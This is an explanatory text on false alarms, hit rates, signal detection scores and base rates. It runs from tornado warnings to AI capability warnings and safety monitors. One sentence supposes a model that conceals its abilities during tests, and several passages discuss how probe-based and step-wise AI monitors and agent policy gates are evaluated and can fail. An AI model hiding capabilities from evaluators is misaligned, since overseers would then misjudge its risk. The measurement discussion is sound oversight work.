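Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across areas with different false-alarm ratios. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between an area and the average), a similar tornado was expected to kill 12 to 29 per cent more people and injure 14 to 32 per cent more. But casualty figures don't show who heard a warning and ignored it, and other differences between areas, such as how many people have a safe place to go, could explain part of the link.

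*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports a telephone survey of 804 people in 17 counties, carried out between 2008 and 2010. People were called within about a month of a tornado or tornado warning in their county. Those in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. By the paper's estimate, a ratio 10 percentage points higher cut the odds of acting by about 18 per cent. If half the people in one county acted, about 45 per cent would act in a similar county with the higher ratio.

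Trainor and colleagues rightly urged caution about this result. Only 11 per cent of the households they tried to survey took part. Since the ratio was the same for everyone in a county, it could take at most 17 values, and a few unusual counties could have produced the whole effect. The result is also odd because it means people acted on a ratio they didn't know. Nearly 65 per cent rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 out of 10, although in most areas more than half the warnings had been false. People's estimates of how common false alarms were did not predict whether they acted.

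Lim and colleagues found almost the reverse in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States in 2016. Neither the actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings in a county predicted whether people said they had acted. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had. The margins of error make it unlikely that a 10-point increase in the ratio cut the odds of acting by more than about 6 per cent, whereas Trainor and colleagues estimated 18 per cent.

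In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) matched a large regional survey to the records of the National Weather Service, which issues tornado warnings. People's experience of false alarms and missed tornadoes partly explained how accurate they thought the warnings were. Those who thought them inaccurate trusted the service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves in response to a hypothetical warning. Because the errors included missed tornadoes, an agency can't protect its reputation simply by warning less often.

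### An experiment with salt and ice

Surveys can't control how many false alarms people receive, but an experiment can. In one reported by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, participants decided on a series of winter nights whether to salt a town's roads. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the details. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. Each participant had 60 nights, 18 of which turned out to be freezing, and most had a computer adviser that recommended salting or not. LeClerc varied how high the chance of frost had to be before the adviser recommended salt, and analysed the results of 354 students:

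| Adviser recommends salt if the chance of frost is at least | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | False-alarm ratio | Trust in the forecasts (1 to 6) | Agreement with the advice, compared with students who had none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 | 0 | 68% | 2.33 | 5% higher |
| 20% | 29 | 2 | 64% | 2.63 | 16% higher |
| 30% | 18 | 6 | 60% | 2.74 | 17% higher |
| 40% | 8 | 11 | 53% | 2.76 | No higher |

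Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, as the cry-wolf idea predicts, but compliance followed a different pattern. Students with the most cautious adviser and students whose adviser missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights both followed the advice less than the two middle groups did.

Some students were right to ignore the advice. With these costs, salting is worth its cost only when the chance of frost is at least 20 per cent, so an adviser that recommends it once the chance reaches 10 per cent sometimes gives bad advice. The experiment therefore mixes a cry-wolf effect with reasonable updating. It also covers only a narrow range of false-alarm ratios, from 53 to 68 per cent, so it can't show what would happen if an adviser were nearly always right.

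Showing some students the probability of frost beside the recommendation helped more than reducing false alarms did. When the adviser used the best threshold, 20 per cent, adding the probability cut the average expected cost of a student's decisions from about $1,050 a night to $991. It also raised agreement with the advice from 11 per cent to 20 per cent above the level among students who received no advice. Raising the threshold to 30 per cent without showing probabilities made no significant difference to cost, trust or compliance.

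### Why the results disagree

One reason is that the studies measured different kinds of response. Ripberger and colleagues asked what people would do, while Trainor and colleagues asked what they had done within the past month or so. Lim and colleagues asked people to recall how they had responded to earlier warnings, and also how a false alarm would affect their later behaviour. About 58 per cent said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, but 44 per cent said they would be more critical of it. Such answers are a poor guide to what people do during a real warning.

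Thinking that false alarms are common also doesn't seem to be the same as distrusting warnings. In the surveys by Lim and colleagues, people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act, and so were people who thought warnings were accurate. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take shelter more often. If so, their answers mainly reflect how much attention they pay and are weak evidence of how false alarms affect trust.

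The actual ratio has a different weakness, which is that it is based on few warnings. The counties in those surveys averaged about 13 in five years, so a single extra tornado could move the ratio by about 8 percentage points. About 30 per cent of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. A household that gets two or three warnings a year can hardly tell a ratio of 75 per cent from one of 90 per cent.

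Explaining why a warning failed may also affect how people respond to later ones. Trainor and colleagues note that nobody told the public when a tornado warning had been false, or why. When they asked people to define a false alarm, 41 per cent described a justified warning of something that then didn't happen, such as a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35 per cent described a warning without good cause, and a few accused forecasters of lying. People may therefore disagree about whether the forecaster was to blame for the same failed warning. But their definitions did not predict whether they acted, and neither this study nor the one by Lim and colleagues compared people who had received an explanation with people who hadn't. LeClerc cites research on warning systems for car drivers in which people tolerated false alarms better if they could recognise the cause.

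People who believe a warning may still be unable to act on it. Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk*, interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that killed 16 people in Georgia on 22 January 2017. The survivors had followed the threat closely and tried to manage it, but many had no safe place to go. Most of the dead had lived in two manufactured-home parks, neither of which had a storm shelter. Some of those who died may have ignored the warning, and they could not be interviewed, but the survivors' accounts show that inaction is weak evidence of disbelief. Similarly, a ministry may believe a warning about an AI model but be unable to act because it has no legal power over the developer.

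### From households to governments

None of these studies tested government officials or covered warnings about AI, so using them to argue that false alarms about AI will make ministers stop listening relies on an analogy.

In some ways, governments should be less prone than households to ignoring warnings after false alarms. A household cannot easily look up how often its local warnings have been false, but a government office can keep a record of each sender's warnings and ask for the evidence behind a new one. If AISI reports that a model completed a simulated attack, officials can examine the test itself, even if recent warnings from other sources were wrong.

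But institutional memory is selective, as the examples of swine flu and GPT-2 showed. A company facing restrictions or an opposition party can quote an old false alarm for years without mentioning the warnings that came true. An unnecessary response also harms a minister more than a household. A family that shelters from a tornado that never arrives loses perhaps half an hour, and Lim and colleagues found that people mostly felt relief and gratitude when a warning proved false. A minister who needlessly shuts down a popular AI model can expect lawsuits and hostile headlines. Because of these incentives, false alarms could make officials slower to act even while they still believe the sender.

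The tornado research is even less useful for understanding alarm fatigue in government. Lim and colleagues found no effect from the number of warnings, but two or three a year are too few to cause fatigue, and a cyber-security office may receive far more than that in a day.

### What a warning agency can do

The evidence is best for including a probability in the warning. Besides the salting experiment, PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two experiments that compared a standard warning map with maps that showed the chance of a tornado. People who saw the probabilities understood the danger better and trusted the warning more. Colour-coding caused several misunderstandings, so an agency should probably print the number on the map, with or without shading.

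Probabilities also change what counts as an error. If an agency says that an attack will happen and none does, it looks wrong. If it issues ten warnings that each give a 30 per cent chance, no attack should follow about seven of them, and a critic would have to show that 30 per cent was too high. This works only if the probabilities are reasonably accurate. The frost probabilities in the experiment came from real weather forecasts, which forecasters can check against the temperature every morning. An agency warning of a new kind of AI attack has no past results to check its probability against, so it should explain how it reached the figure.

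Agencies that receive complaints about false alarms may prefer to warn less often. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that American forecasters have adopted a higher threshold for warnings and are more likely to miss storms as a result. The economist Kevin Simmons told the newspaper he saw merit in reducing false alarms, whereas Lim and colleagues advise forecasters in doubt to issue the warning. However, Simmons's earlier research with Sutter found that false alarms and warning times had about equal effects on casualties, and concluded that the weather service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms in exchange for better detection, or the reverse.

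There is less evidence for explaining near misses and correcting false alarms in public, but both take little effort. The evidence comes mainly from the research on drivers and from the confusion among people who were never told why a tornado warning failed. Suppose an agency warns hospitals to expect an AI-assisted attack within a month, and no hospital reports one. The agency could then publish what it had known and say whether attackers had tried and failed, had gone elsewhere, or had probably never planned an attack. If hospitals had blocked several attempts, their managers would learn that the danger was real and that their precautions had worked. If the agency had misread its evidence, it should say so and explain what it will do differently. Rivals could quote the admission, but they would probably have quoted the failed warning even if the agency had never explained it.

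## Measuring accuracy with hit rates, false alarms and signal detection

An agency that changes its alarm threshold needs to know afterwards whether its warnings have become better or only less frequent. Meteorologists have argued about how to measure this since 1884, when John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. The argument over his figures produced several of the scores that weather services still use.

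### Finley's 96.6 per cent

From March to May 1884, Finley studied weather maps drawn each morning and afternoon. For each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, he stated whether conditions favoured a tornado over the next 8 hours, or in some cases 16. According to Murphy's *The Finley Affair* (1996), he counted a tornado forecast as right if at least one funnel cloud appeared inside the district in time. These were his results:

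| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 misses | 2,680 correct rejections | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley judged his forecasts by accuracy, the share of all forecasts that were right. He was right 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6 per cent. Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out a "serious fallacy". Someone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2 per cent.

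Accuracy fails here because tornadoes occurred on only 1.8 per cent of the occasions, so almost the whole score comes from quiet weather. Finley made 95 errors, while someone who never forecast a tornado would have made only 51, but would have missed every tornado, which accuracy does not take into account. Stephenson (2000) shows in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* that Finley could also have raised his accuracy by tossing a coin whenever he was about to forecast a tornado and keeping the forecast only on heads. His hits would have fallen from 28 to about 14, but his accuracy would have risen to 97.4 per cent.

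Yet Finley clearly had some skill. If he had scattered his 100 tornado forecasts at random, about 2 of them would have coincided with a tornado, but 28 did. A useful measure has to reflect that skill and separate it from how readily he forecast a tornado.

### Two overlapping distributions

Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the mid-twentieth century for problems such as reading a radar screen, makes this separation. If Finley had turned each weather map into one number, the strength of the evidence for a tornado, the numbers would vary around a low average on quiet occasions and a higher one on tornado occasions. Each group would form a bell curve when plotted, and the two curves would overlap because some quiet occasions look threatening and some tornadoes form in unremarkable weather.

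Finley forecasts a tornado when the number is above his alarm threshold. The hit rate is the share of the tornado curve above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the quiet curve above it. Finley's hit rate is 28/51, or 54.9 per cent, and his false-alarm rate is 72/2,752, or 2.6 per cent.

These two percentages are enough to work out how far apart the curves are. Statisticians convert a percentage into a z-score, which is the point on a standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, that has that percentage of the curve below it. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Finley's false-alarm rate puts his threshold 1.94 standard deviations above the average quiet occasion. His hit rate puts the same threshold 0.12 standard deviations below the average tornado occasion. The distance between the two averages is therefore 1.94 + 0.12 = 2.06. This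 distance is called sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = 0.12 − (−1.94) = 2.06

If the maps had given Finley no information, the curves would have coincided and d′ would have been 0. A d′ of 4 would mean that he almost never confused the two kinds of weather.

The other quantity is the criterion, which measures how ready someone is to raise the alarm:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] = −½ × (0.12 − 1.94) = 0.91

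A criterion of 0 puts the threshold halfway between the two averages. Finley's threshold was 0.91 standard deviations beyond halfway, so he was fairly reluctant to forecast a tornado. His reluctance was reasonable, because with a threshold at the halfway point he would have caught about 43 of the 51 tornadoes but also raised more than 400 false alarms.

These calculations assume that both bell curves are equally wide. Nobody can check that from one table, since it shows only one threshold.

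### Moving the threshold

If we accept the assumption, we can calculate how Finley would have done with the same maps and the same skill but a different threshold. The middle row shows his real results and the others are estimates:

| Threshold, in standard deviations above the average quiet occasion | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Hit rate | False-alarm ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
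| 1.0 | 44 | 7 | 437 | 86% | 91% | 84.2% |
| 1.5 | 36 | 15 | 184 | 71% | 84% | 92.9% |
| 1.94 (Finley) | 28 | 23 | 72 | 55% | 72% | 96.6% |
| 2.5 | 17 | 34 | 17 | 33% | 50% | 98.2% |
| 3.0 | 9 | 42 | 4 | 17% | 31% | 98.4% |

d′ is 2.06 in every row. Finley could have raised his hit rate from 55 to 86 per cent just by forecasting tornadoes nearly five times as often, without getting any better at predicting them. Similarly, the imaginary agency that examined 200 AI models under three thresholds had hit rates ranging from 50 to 90 per cent, but its d′ was close to 2 each time. An agency that announces a higher hit rate should therefore publish its false alarms alongside it.

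Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. It starts at the bottom left corner, where the forecaster never warns and both rates are zero. As the threshold comes down, the curve climbs steeply at first, because the earliest warnings go to the most threatening cases. It then flattens towards the top right corner, where the forecaster always warns and both rates are 100 per cent. Guessing gives a straight diagonal line between the two corners. Changing the threshold moves a forecaster along the same curve, while better evidence gives a new curve that passes closer to the top left corner.

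People often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect evidence. The area is the chance that the evidence was stronger on a randomly chosen tornado occasion than on a randomly chosen quiet one. With a d′ of 2.06, it is about 0.93. Even with an area this high, 72 per cent of Finley's tornado forecasts were wrong, because there were so many more quiet occasions than tornado occasions.

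Developers of AI monitoring tools face the same gap. A probe, one kind of monitor, uses signals inside a language model to score how likely the model is to be doing something harmful. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) argues that a good area under the curve does not establish that an alarm built on the probe will work in use. In its tests, the verdict on an alarm also depended on factors such as what counted as one case and whether a threshold set on one group of cases still worked on another.

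American tornado warnings show both kinds of change in practice. Brooks and Correia, in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, calculated that forecasters warned of 26 per cent of tornadoes before they formed in 1986, 70 per cent in 2011 and only 50 per cent in 2016. The false-alarm ratio also fell from 2012. Fewer hits together with fewer false alarms is what we would expect if forecasters had raised their threshold, and Brooks and Correia read it as a sign that the weather service had begun to care more about false alarms. (Warnings also became about four minutes shorter at that time, which complicates the comparison.)

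The earlier rise is more disputed. Brooks suggested in 2004 that the improvement between the early and late 1990s came mainly from a lower threshold. Glahn (2005) objected that this conclusion rested on an assumed number of correct rejections, which nobody had counted. He also pointed out that between 1986 and 2003 the hit rate more than doubled while the false-alarm ratio fell. A lower threshold alone can't do that, because in the table the ratio gets worse every time the hit rate improves. So forecasters probably had better evidence, and the new radars that the weather service installed in the 1990s are an obvious source of it. But Glahn conceded that staff had also become more persistent in checking for tornadoes where they had issued a warning, which would increase the number of recorded hits even if the warnings were no better.

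### Scores for rare events

Weather services often want one number instead of two. Here are the main candidates, with Finley's real results beside those he could have expected from the coin toss:

| Score | Calculation | Finley | After the coin toss | Needs a count of correct rejections? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (hits + correct rejections) ÷ all cases | 0.97 | 0.97, slightly higher | Yes |
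| False-alarm ratio (lower is better) | false alarms ÷ warnings | 0.72 | 0.73 | No |
| Critical success index | hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms) | 0.23 | 0.16 | No |
| Peirce's score | hit rate − false-alarm rate | 0.52 | 0.26 | Yes |
| Extremal dependence index (EDI) | (log F − log H) ÷ (log F + log H), where H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate | 0.72 | 0.54 | Yes |

The coin toss barely changes the false-alarm ratio, because the ratio leaves out misses. A forecaster who issued only one warning in a career and happened to be right would have a perfect ratio of 0.

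Gilbert proposed what is now called the critical success index in his reply to Finley. The index leaves out correct rejections, so forecasters cannot raise their score by correctly predicting that nothing will happen on quiet days. Gilbert saw that it tends to be higher for common events than for rare ones. Using it to compare an agency that warns of daily phishing attacks with one that warns of attacks on power stations would therefore be unfair to the second.

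The philosopher Charles Peirce published his score, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, in November 1884. He reasoned that if an infallible forecaster made some of the forecasts and someone guessing at random made the rest, the score would equal the infallible forecaster's share. For Finley's results, that share would be 52 per cent.

Peirce's score penalizes false alarms very lightly when events are rare. There were 54 times as many quiet occasions as tornadoes, so one extra hit raises the score as much as 54 extra false alarms lower it. The score is highest in the first row of the threshold table, which has 437 false alarms. Accuracy, which counts a miss and a false alarm equally, is highest in the last row, where Finley misses 42 tornadoes. The critical success index is highest in the fourth row. Choosing a score therefore means deciding how many false alarms to accept for each extra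 hit, and that decision should depend on how much harm misses and false alarms do.

Scores also become harder to interpret as events become more extreme. In *The extreme dependency score*, Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008) examined 6,266 British Met Office forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland. They repeatedly raised the amount of rain that counted as an event and recalculated the scores. As events became rarer, the hit rate, the critical success index and Peirce's score all shrank towards zero, while accuracy rose towards 100 per cent, as it would for random guesses. The shrinking scores make extreme events look impossible to forecast, even when the forecasts remain far better than chance.

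The EDI, from Ferro and Stephenson's *Extremal Dependence Indices*, is designed to avoid this. It compares how fast the hit rate and the false-alarm rate shrink as events become rarer, instead of how large they are. Random guessing scores 0 and perfect forecasting scores 1. Suppose forecasters catch 32 per cent of heavy storms with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and 10 per cent of extreme storms with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent. Peirce's score falls from 0.31 to 0.10, but the EDI is 0.60 in both cases, because the hit rate's fall by a factor of about 3 is offset by the false-alarm rate's fall by a factor of 100.

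Ferro and Stephenson also proposed a symmetric version, SEDI, which adds matching terms for misses and correct rejections. Finley scores 0.75 on it. They recommend calculating either index only after adjusting the warning threshold so that there are as many warnings as events. Finley forecast almost twice as many tornadoes as occurred, so his scores of 0.72 and 0.75 are rough. SEDI is now used in practice. *FuXi-Extreme* (2023), for example, uses it to evaluate a machine-learning weather model on extreme rain and wind, because the critical success index tends to zero for such events.

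### Warnings given as probabilities

All these scores require yes-or-no forecasts. If an agency gives probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event and 0 for none. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30 per cent scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the event happens and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it doesn't.

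The Brier score is "proper", which means that forecasters minimise their expected penalty by giving the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 30 per cent and says so has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. The expected penalty would rise to 0.25 if they said 50 per cent and 0.30 if they said 0. Ferro (2017), in *Ensemble verification and extreme events*, recommends proper scores for ranking probability forecasts, since any other kind gives forecasters a reason to report probabilities they don't believe.

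Finley's table shows how much a probability can add. If we read his forecasts as claims of 100 per cent and 0 per cent, his Brier score is 95/2,803, or 0.034. Someone who gave the average frequency of 1.8 per cent every time would have scored 0.018, so Finley again loses to a forecaster who ignores the weather. But suppose he had said "28 per cent" instead of "tornado" and "0.9 per cent" instead of "no tornado". His score would then have been 0.015, about 14 per cent better than giving the average each time. He would have known no more than before and would only have described it more honestly. (The comparison flatters him a little, because those percentages come from the same results that we are using to score them.)

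A low Brier score means little by itself for rare events, so agencies should report how much their forecasts improve on always predicting the average frequency. Even then, the score distinguishes poorly between small probabilities. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, an agency that says 1 in 10,000 is wrong by a factor of ten. Yet its expected score is only about one part in 1,200 worse than if it had given the true chance, a difference too small to detect in any realistic record of catastrophes.

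### The same methods applied to AI warnings

The first difficulty in filling in Finley's table for AI warnings is counting the correct rejections. An analyst would have to decide what counts as one occasion, which could be a model, a week, or an hour of one agent's work. Glahn notes that modern tornado warnings also lack this count, because forecasters can issue a warning at any moment and nobody records each moment when they don't.

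The choice can greatly change the false-alarm rate and d′. Suppose Finley had also made forecasts for midwinter, when tornadoes are very rare, and had added 24,120 easy correct rejections. His false-alarm rate would have dropped from 2.6 to 0.27 per cent, and his d′ would have risen from 2.06 to about 2.9. His hit rate, false-alarm ratio and critical success index would not have changed. An AI agency could likewise raise its d′ by counting harmless systems, such as spreadsheet assistants, as correct rejections when it issued no warning about them.

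Weather researchers deal with this by choosing a fixed unit to count and leaving out the easy cases. Researchers at NOAA, the US agency that includes the National Weather Service, divided the map into grid points and scored each one every minute. They used radar data to decide which quiet points counted as correct rejections, so that places under clear skies did not inflate the total. Capability warnings could be scored in a similar way by counting each new frontier model once, and only if it belongs to a group in which the danger is plausible. That would give a meaningful false-alarm rate, but it would be based on perhaps a few dozen cases a year.

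The unit also matters for automated monitors. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) considers monitors that check a language model's output step by step, and defines false-alarm risk as the chance of at least one alarm in a safe sequence. If a monitor has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm at each step and the steps are independent, it will wrongly interrupt about 63 per cent of safe 100-step tasks, even though its vendor could quote a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

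Errors in the record of events can also distort hit rates. Finley admitted that his more than 800 reporting stations were too few to cover the districts, so his records must have left out some tornadoes. If ten went unrecorded, his true hit rate was 46 per cent if he had forecast none of them and 62 per cent if he had forecast them all. AI incidents can stay hidden for longer than tornadoes. The June intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, for example, would have been missing from the government's own records in August 2026.

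The hit rate also depends on how a hit is defined. In 2016, American forecasters had a hit rate of 50 per cent for tornadoes if only warnings issued before the tornado formed are counted, and 64 per cent if warnings issued while it was on the ground are included. An AI agency would similarly have to decide whether to count a warning sent when attackers are already inside a network.

#### Cases that are not independent

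The formulas treat cases as independent, like coin tosses, but AI warnings tend to come in groups. Ten agencies may warn about one model based on a single developer's report, and if that report is wrong, all ten warnings are wrong. If the same weakness in OpenAI's controls let its agents reach both the Medicare portal and Hugging Face, those two intrusions provide little more evidence about the world's warning systems than one would.

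Statisticians correct for this by calculating how many independent cases a grouped set is worth. With n cases in groups of m, and a correlation of r within each group, the number is n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]. Take 30 warnings in three groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.8. They are worth 30 ÷ 8.2, or fewer than four independent warnings. The correlation is hard to estimate for AI, but an analyst can at least report the number of separate underlying events beside the number of warnings. (Finley's 51 tornado occasions have the same weakness, since one weather system can cross several districts.)

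#### Too few events

The hardest problem to fix is the small number of events. Finley's hit rate of 55 per cent is based on 51 tornado occasions, and Stephenson calculates a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way at 95 per cent confidence. If three serious AI incidents occurred in a year and an agency had warned of two, its hit rate would be 67 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 9 to 99 per cent.

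That range covers the true hit rates that could plausibly have produced two hits out of three. If the true rate were 9 per cent, the agency would catch two or more of three events about one time in 40. If it were 99 per cent, the agency would miss at least one of the three about one time in 40. Rates outside the range would make such a result even less likely, so statisticians conventionally rule them out. The approximate formula that Stephenson uses for Finley gives a narrower range, 21 to 94 per cent, but an official still could not tell whether the agency was nearly useless or nearly perfect.

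More events narrow the range slowly:

| Events warned of | Hit rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 9% to 99% |
| 20 of 30 | 67% | 47% to 83% |
| 200 of 300 | 67% | 61% to 72% |

An agency needs about 96 independent events to estimate a hit rate near 50 per cent to within 10 percentage points. At three events a year, that would take 32 years, and both the models and the agency's methods would change greatly in that time. A perfect record causes a different problem. Three hits out of three give a hit rate of 100 per cent, which makes both its z-score and d′ infinite. Analysts avoid this by adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss before they calculate, which changes the hit rate to four out of five, or 80 per cent. This correction is sensible, but with so few events, the imaginary ones affect the result almost as much as the real ones.

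The EDI and SEDI prevent a score from shrinking merely because an event is rare, but they don't solve this problem, because they need a hit rate and any uncertainty in it carries over into the index. For the gravest AI dangers, a d′ or an EDI calculated from public warnings in 2026 would look more precise than it is.

### What agencies can still measure

An agency can measure its skill on smaller events that happen often. Suppose it forecasts each month which of 40 newly disclosed software flaws attackers will exploit with the help of AI. After a year it has made 480 forecasts. If attackers exploited 60 of the flaws and the agency had picked 42 of them, its hit rate is 70 per cent, with a confidence interval from about 57 to 81 per cent. It can also count its correct rejections, because the list of flaws was fixed in advance. If it gives probabilities, it can check whether attackers exploited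 about 30 per cent of the flaws it rated at 30 per cent.

Skill on small events may not carry over to large ones, and it is hard to say whether it will be better or worse. At Eskdalemuir, forecasters caught a smaller share of the heaviest rainfall than of ordinary rain. Brooks and Correia found the opposite pattern for American tornadoes. For many years after 2000, forecasters warned in advance of about 90 per cent of tornadoes rated 3 on the 0-to-5 damage scale, but only 60 to 70 per cent of those rated 0 or 1. This is probably because the storms behind strong tornadoes are easier to see on radar. More serious AI dangers could also be easier or harder to detect. A large attack may leave more traces than a small one, while a model able to conceal its abilities during tests would leave fewer traces than a weaker model.

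The other option is to plant test cases. If testers mix known dangerous examples with known harmless ones, they can count the cases in every cell of the table and use as many cases as their resources allow. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) describes such a test of AI models that check a programming agent's actions before they take effect. When the rules stated what they did and did not cover, seven of the checking models caught 98 per cent of the hazards. But the cases were all synthetic and covered only 28 of the 67 types of rule. The false-alarm results came from a few hundred harmless actions, and the paper cautions that they do not show how often the checks would interrupt people in real use. It also advises builders to count interruptions per action instead of errors per rule. This is good advice because 20 rules that each wrongly stop 1 per cent of actions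 could together stop about 18 per cent of them.

Governments could plant cases in their own reporting channels too. Over a year, an institute such as AISI might send 100 realistic test reports through the channel that carries real ones, then count how many reached an official with the power to act. If 80 arrived, the true share would probably lie between 71 and 87 per cent, a far more precise estimate than three real incidents could give. The institute would have to reveal each test before anyone shut down a system because of it, and keep the tests rare enough that staff didn't assume every alarming report was a drill.

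The hit rate on planted cases is likely to be higher than the hit rate on real surprises, and planting more cases doesn't remove this bias. Testers can plant only the dangers they have thought of, and they have usually told the monitors or the staff to look for those dangers. No one can calculate the size of the bias until some real surprises have occurred.

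## Base rates and what incident counts can say about them

A hit rate and a false-alarm rate describe how well a test separates dangerous models from harmless ones. But an official who has just received an alarm needs to know the probability that it is true, which statisticians call the predictive value. This depends on both the test and the base rate, which is how common the danger was before the test.

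### One dangerous release in 1,000

Suppose one new model release in 1,000 is truly dangerous, and a test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 100,000 releases, 100 are dangerous and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. So 90 of its 5,085 flags, or 1.8 per cent, are correct.

The base-rate fallacy is mistaking the chance that a dangerous model is flagged for the chance that a flagged model is dangerous. Many people would make this mistake here and guess that a flagged model has a near 90 per cent chance of being dangerous, because they ignore how few releases were dangerous.

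Bayes' rule gives the right answer in one line if we write probabilities as odds:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The odds that a model is dangerous are 1 to 999 before the test. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the test flags a dangerous model than a harmless one, here 90% ÷ 5% = 18. The odds after a flag are 18 to 999, which is again a probability of 1.8 per cent. Finley's tornado forecasts had a similar likelihood ratio, about 21, but 28 per cent of them were right because tornadoes were much more common in his data than dangerous releases are in this example.

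For a flag to have an even chance of being right, the likelihood ratio would have to be 999. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, even a test that caught every dangerous model would have a ratio of only 20, so nearly all the improvement has to come from fewer false alarms. With a hit rate of 90 per cent, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09 per cent, or about one harmless model in 1,100. To show that a test was that good, its makers would have to try it on thousands of models they knew to be harmless.

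Computer-security specialists have long known about this problem. In 2000 Stefan Axelsson argued that an intrusion detector needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high hit rate. Suppose a network logs a million events a day, 20 of which belong to an attack. A detector that catches all 20 but wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000 will produce about 1,000 false alarms a day, so only 2 per cent of its alarms will be true. For two alarms in three to be true, it could wrongly flag only one harmless event in 100,000. Erbacher (2022) recalls in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the data-mining detectors popular when Axelsson wrote never got their false-alarm rates low enough to be useful, and adds that people in the field still lack a clear idea of what "low" means.

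### What a second test adds

If a second team tests the flagged model with an independent, equally accurate method and also flags it, the official can multiply the odds by 18 again. The odds become 324 to 999, a chance of about 25 per cent. A third independent flag would raise the chance to 85 per cent. Requiring more flags also increases misses. A rule that requires two flags catches only 81 of every 100 dangerous models, and a rule that requires three catches 73.

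Testers who share methods add much less evidence than independent ones. Two teams might use the same practice networks or the same automated grader, and both would then wrongly flag a harmless model that had seen the answers during training. Suppose the second test is as good as the first on its own, but repeats half of the first test's false alarms. Once the first test has flagged a model, the second will flag it 90 per cent of the time if it is dangerous and 50 per cent of the time if it is harmless. The second flag's likelihood ratio is only 1.8, and the probability that a model flagged twice is dangerous is 3 per cent. An official who assumed that the tests were independent would put it at 25 per cent.

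### When the danger is no longer rare

One in 1,000 may be far too low a base rate for new frontier models, since Anthropic found that several other models could match what the jailbroken Fable 5 had done. If dangerous capability is common, the same test gives very different answers:

| Share of releases that are dangerous | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Chance that an unflagged model is dangerous |
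|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 9.5% |

In the last row, an official should usually believe a flag and worry more about the models that passed, because almost one in ten of those is dangerous.

This objection is right about some warnings. The low base rate might suit a check on every model uploaded to a public platform, since most of those are small or copies of others. It would be a poor choice for the few dozen frontier models released in a year, at least for hacking. The right base rate also depends on what "dangerous" means. If it means able to do something that no public tool can already do, few releases will qualify, even in a year when every new model is good at hacking.

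A capability can also be common without causing frequent harm. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) expresses the expected loss from an automated system as the product of three factors: the chance that it fails, the chance that a failure leads to harm, and the average severity of that harm. The second factor depends on how much the system can do before a person can stop it. Warnings about capabilities and warnings about incidents therefore need different base rates. Testing every new frontier model would give a fair estimate of the capability rate, but the incident rate has to come from records of what has gone wrong, and those records are incomplete. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) notes the same difficulty for intrusion detection, where correcting for the base rate may require an estimate of how common unknown attacks are.

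### Where the databases get their incidents

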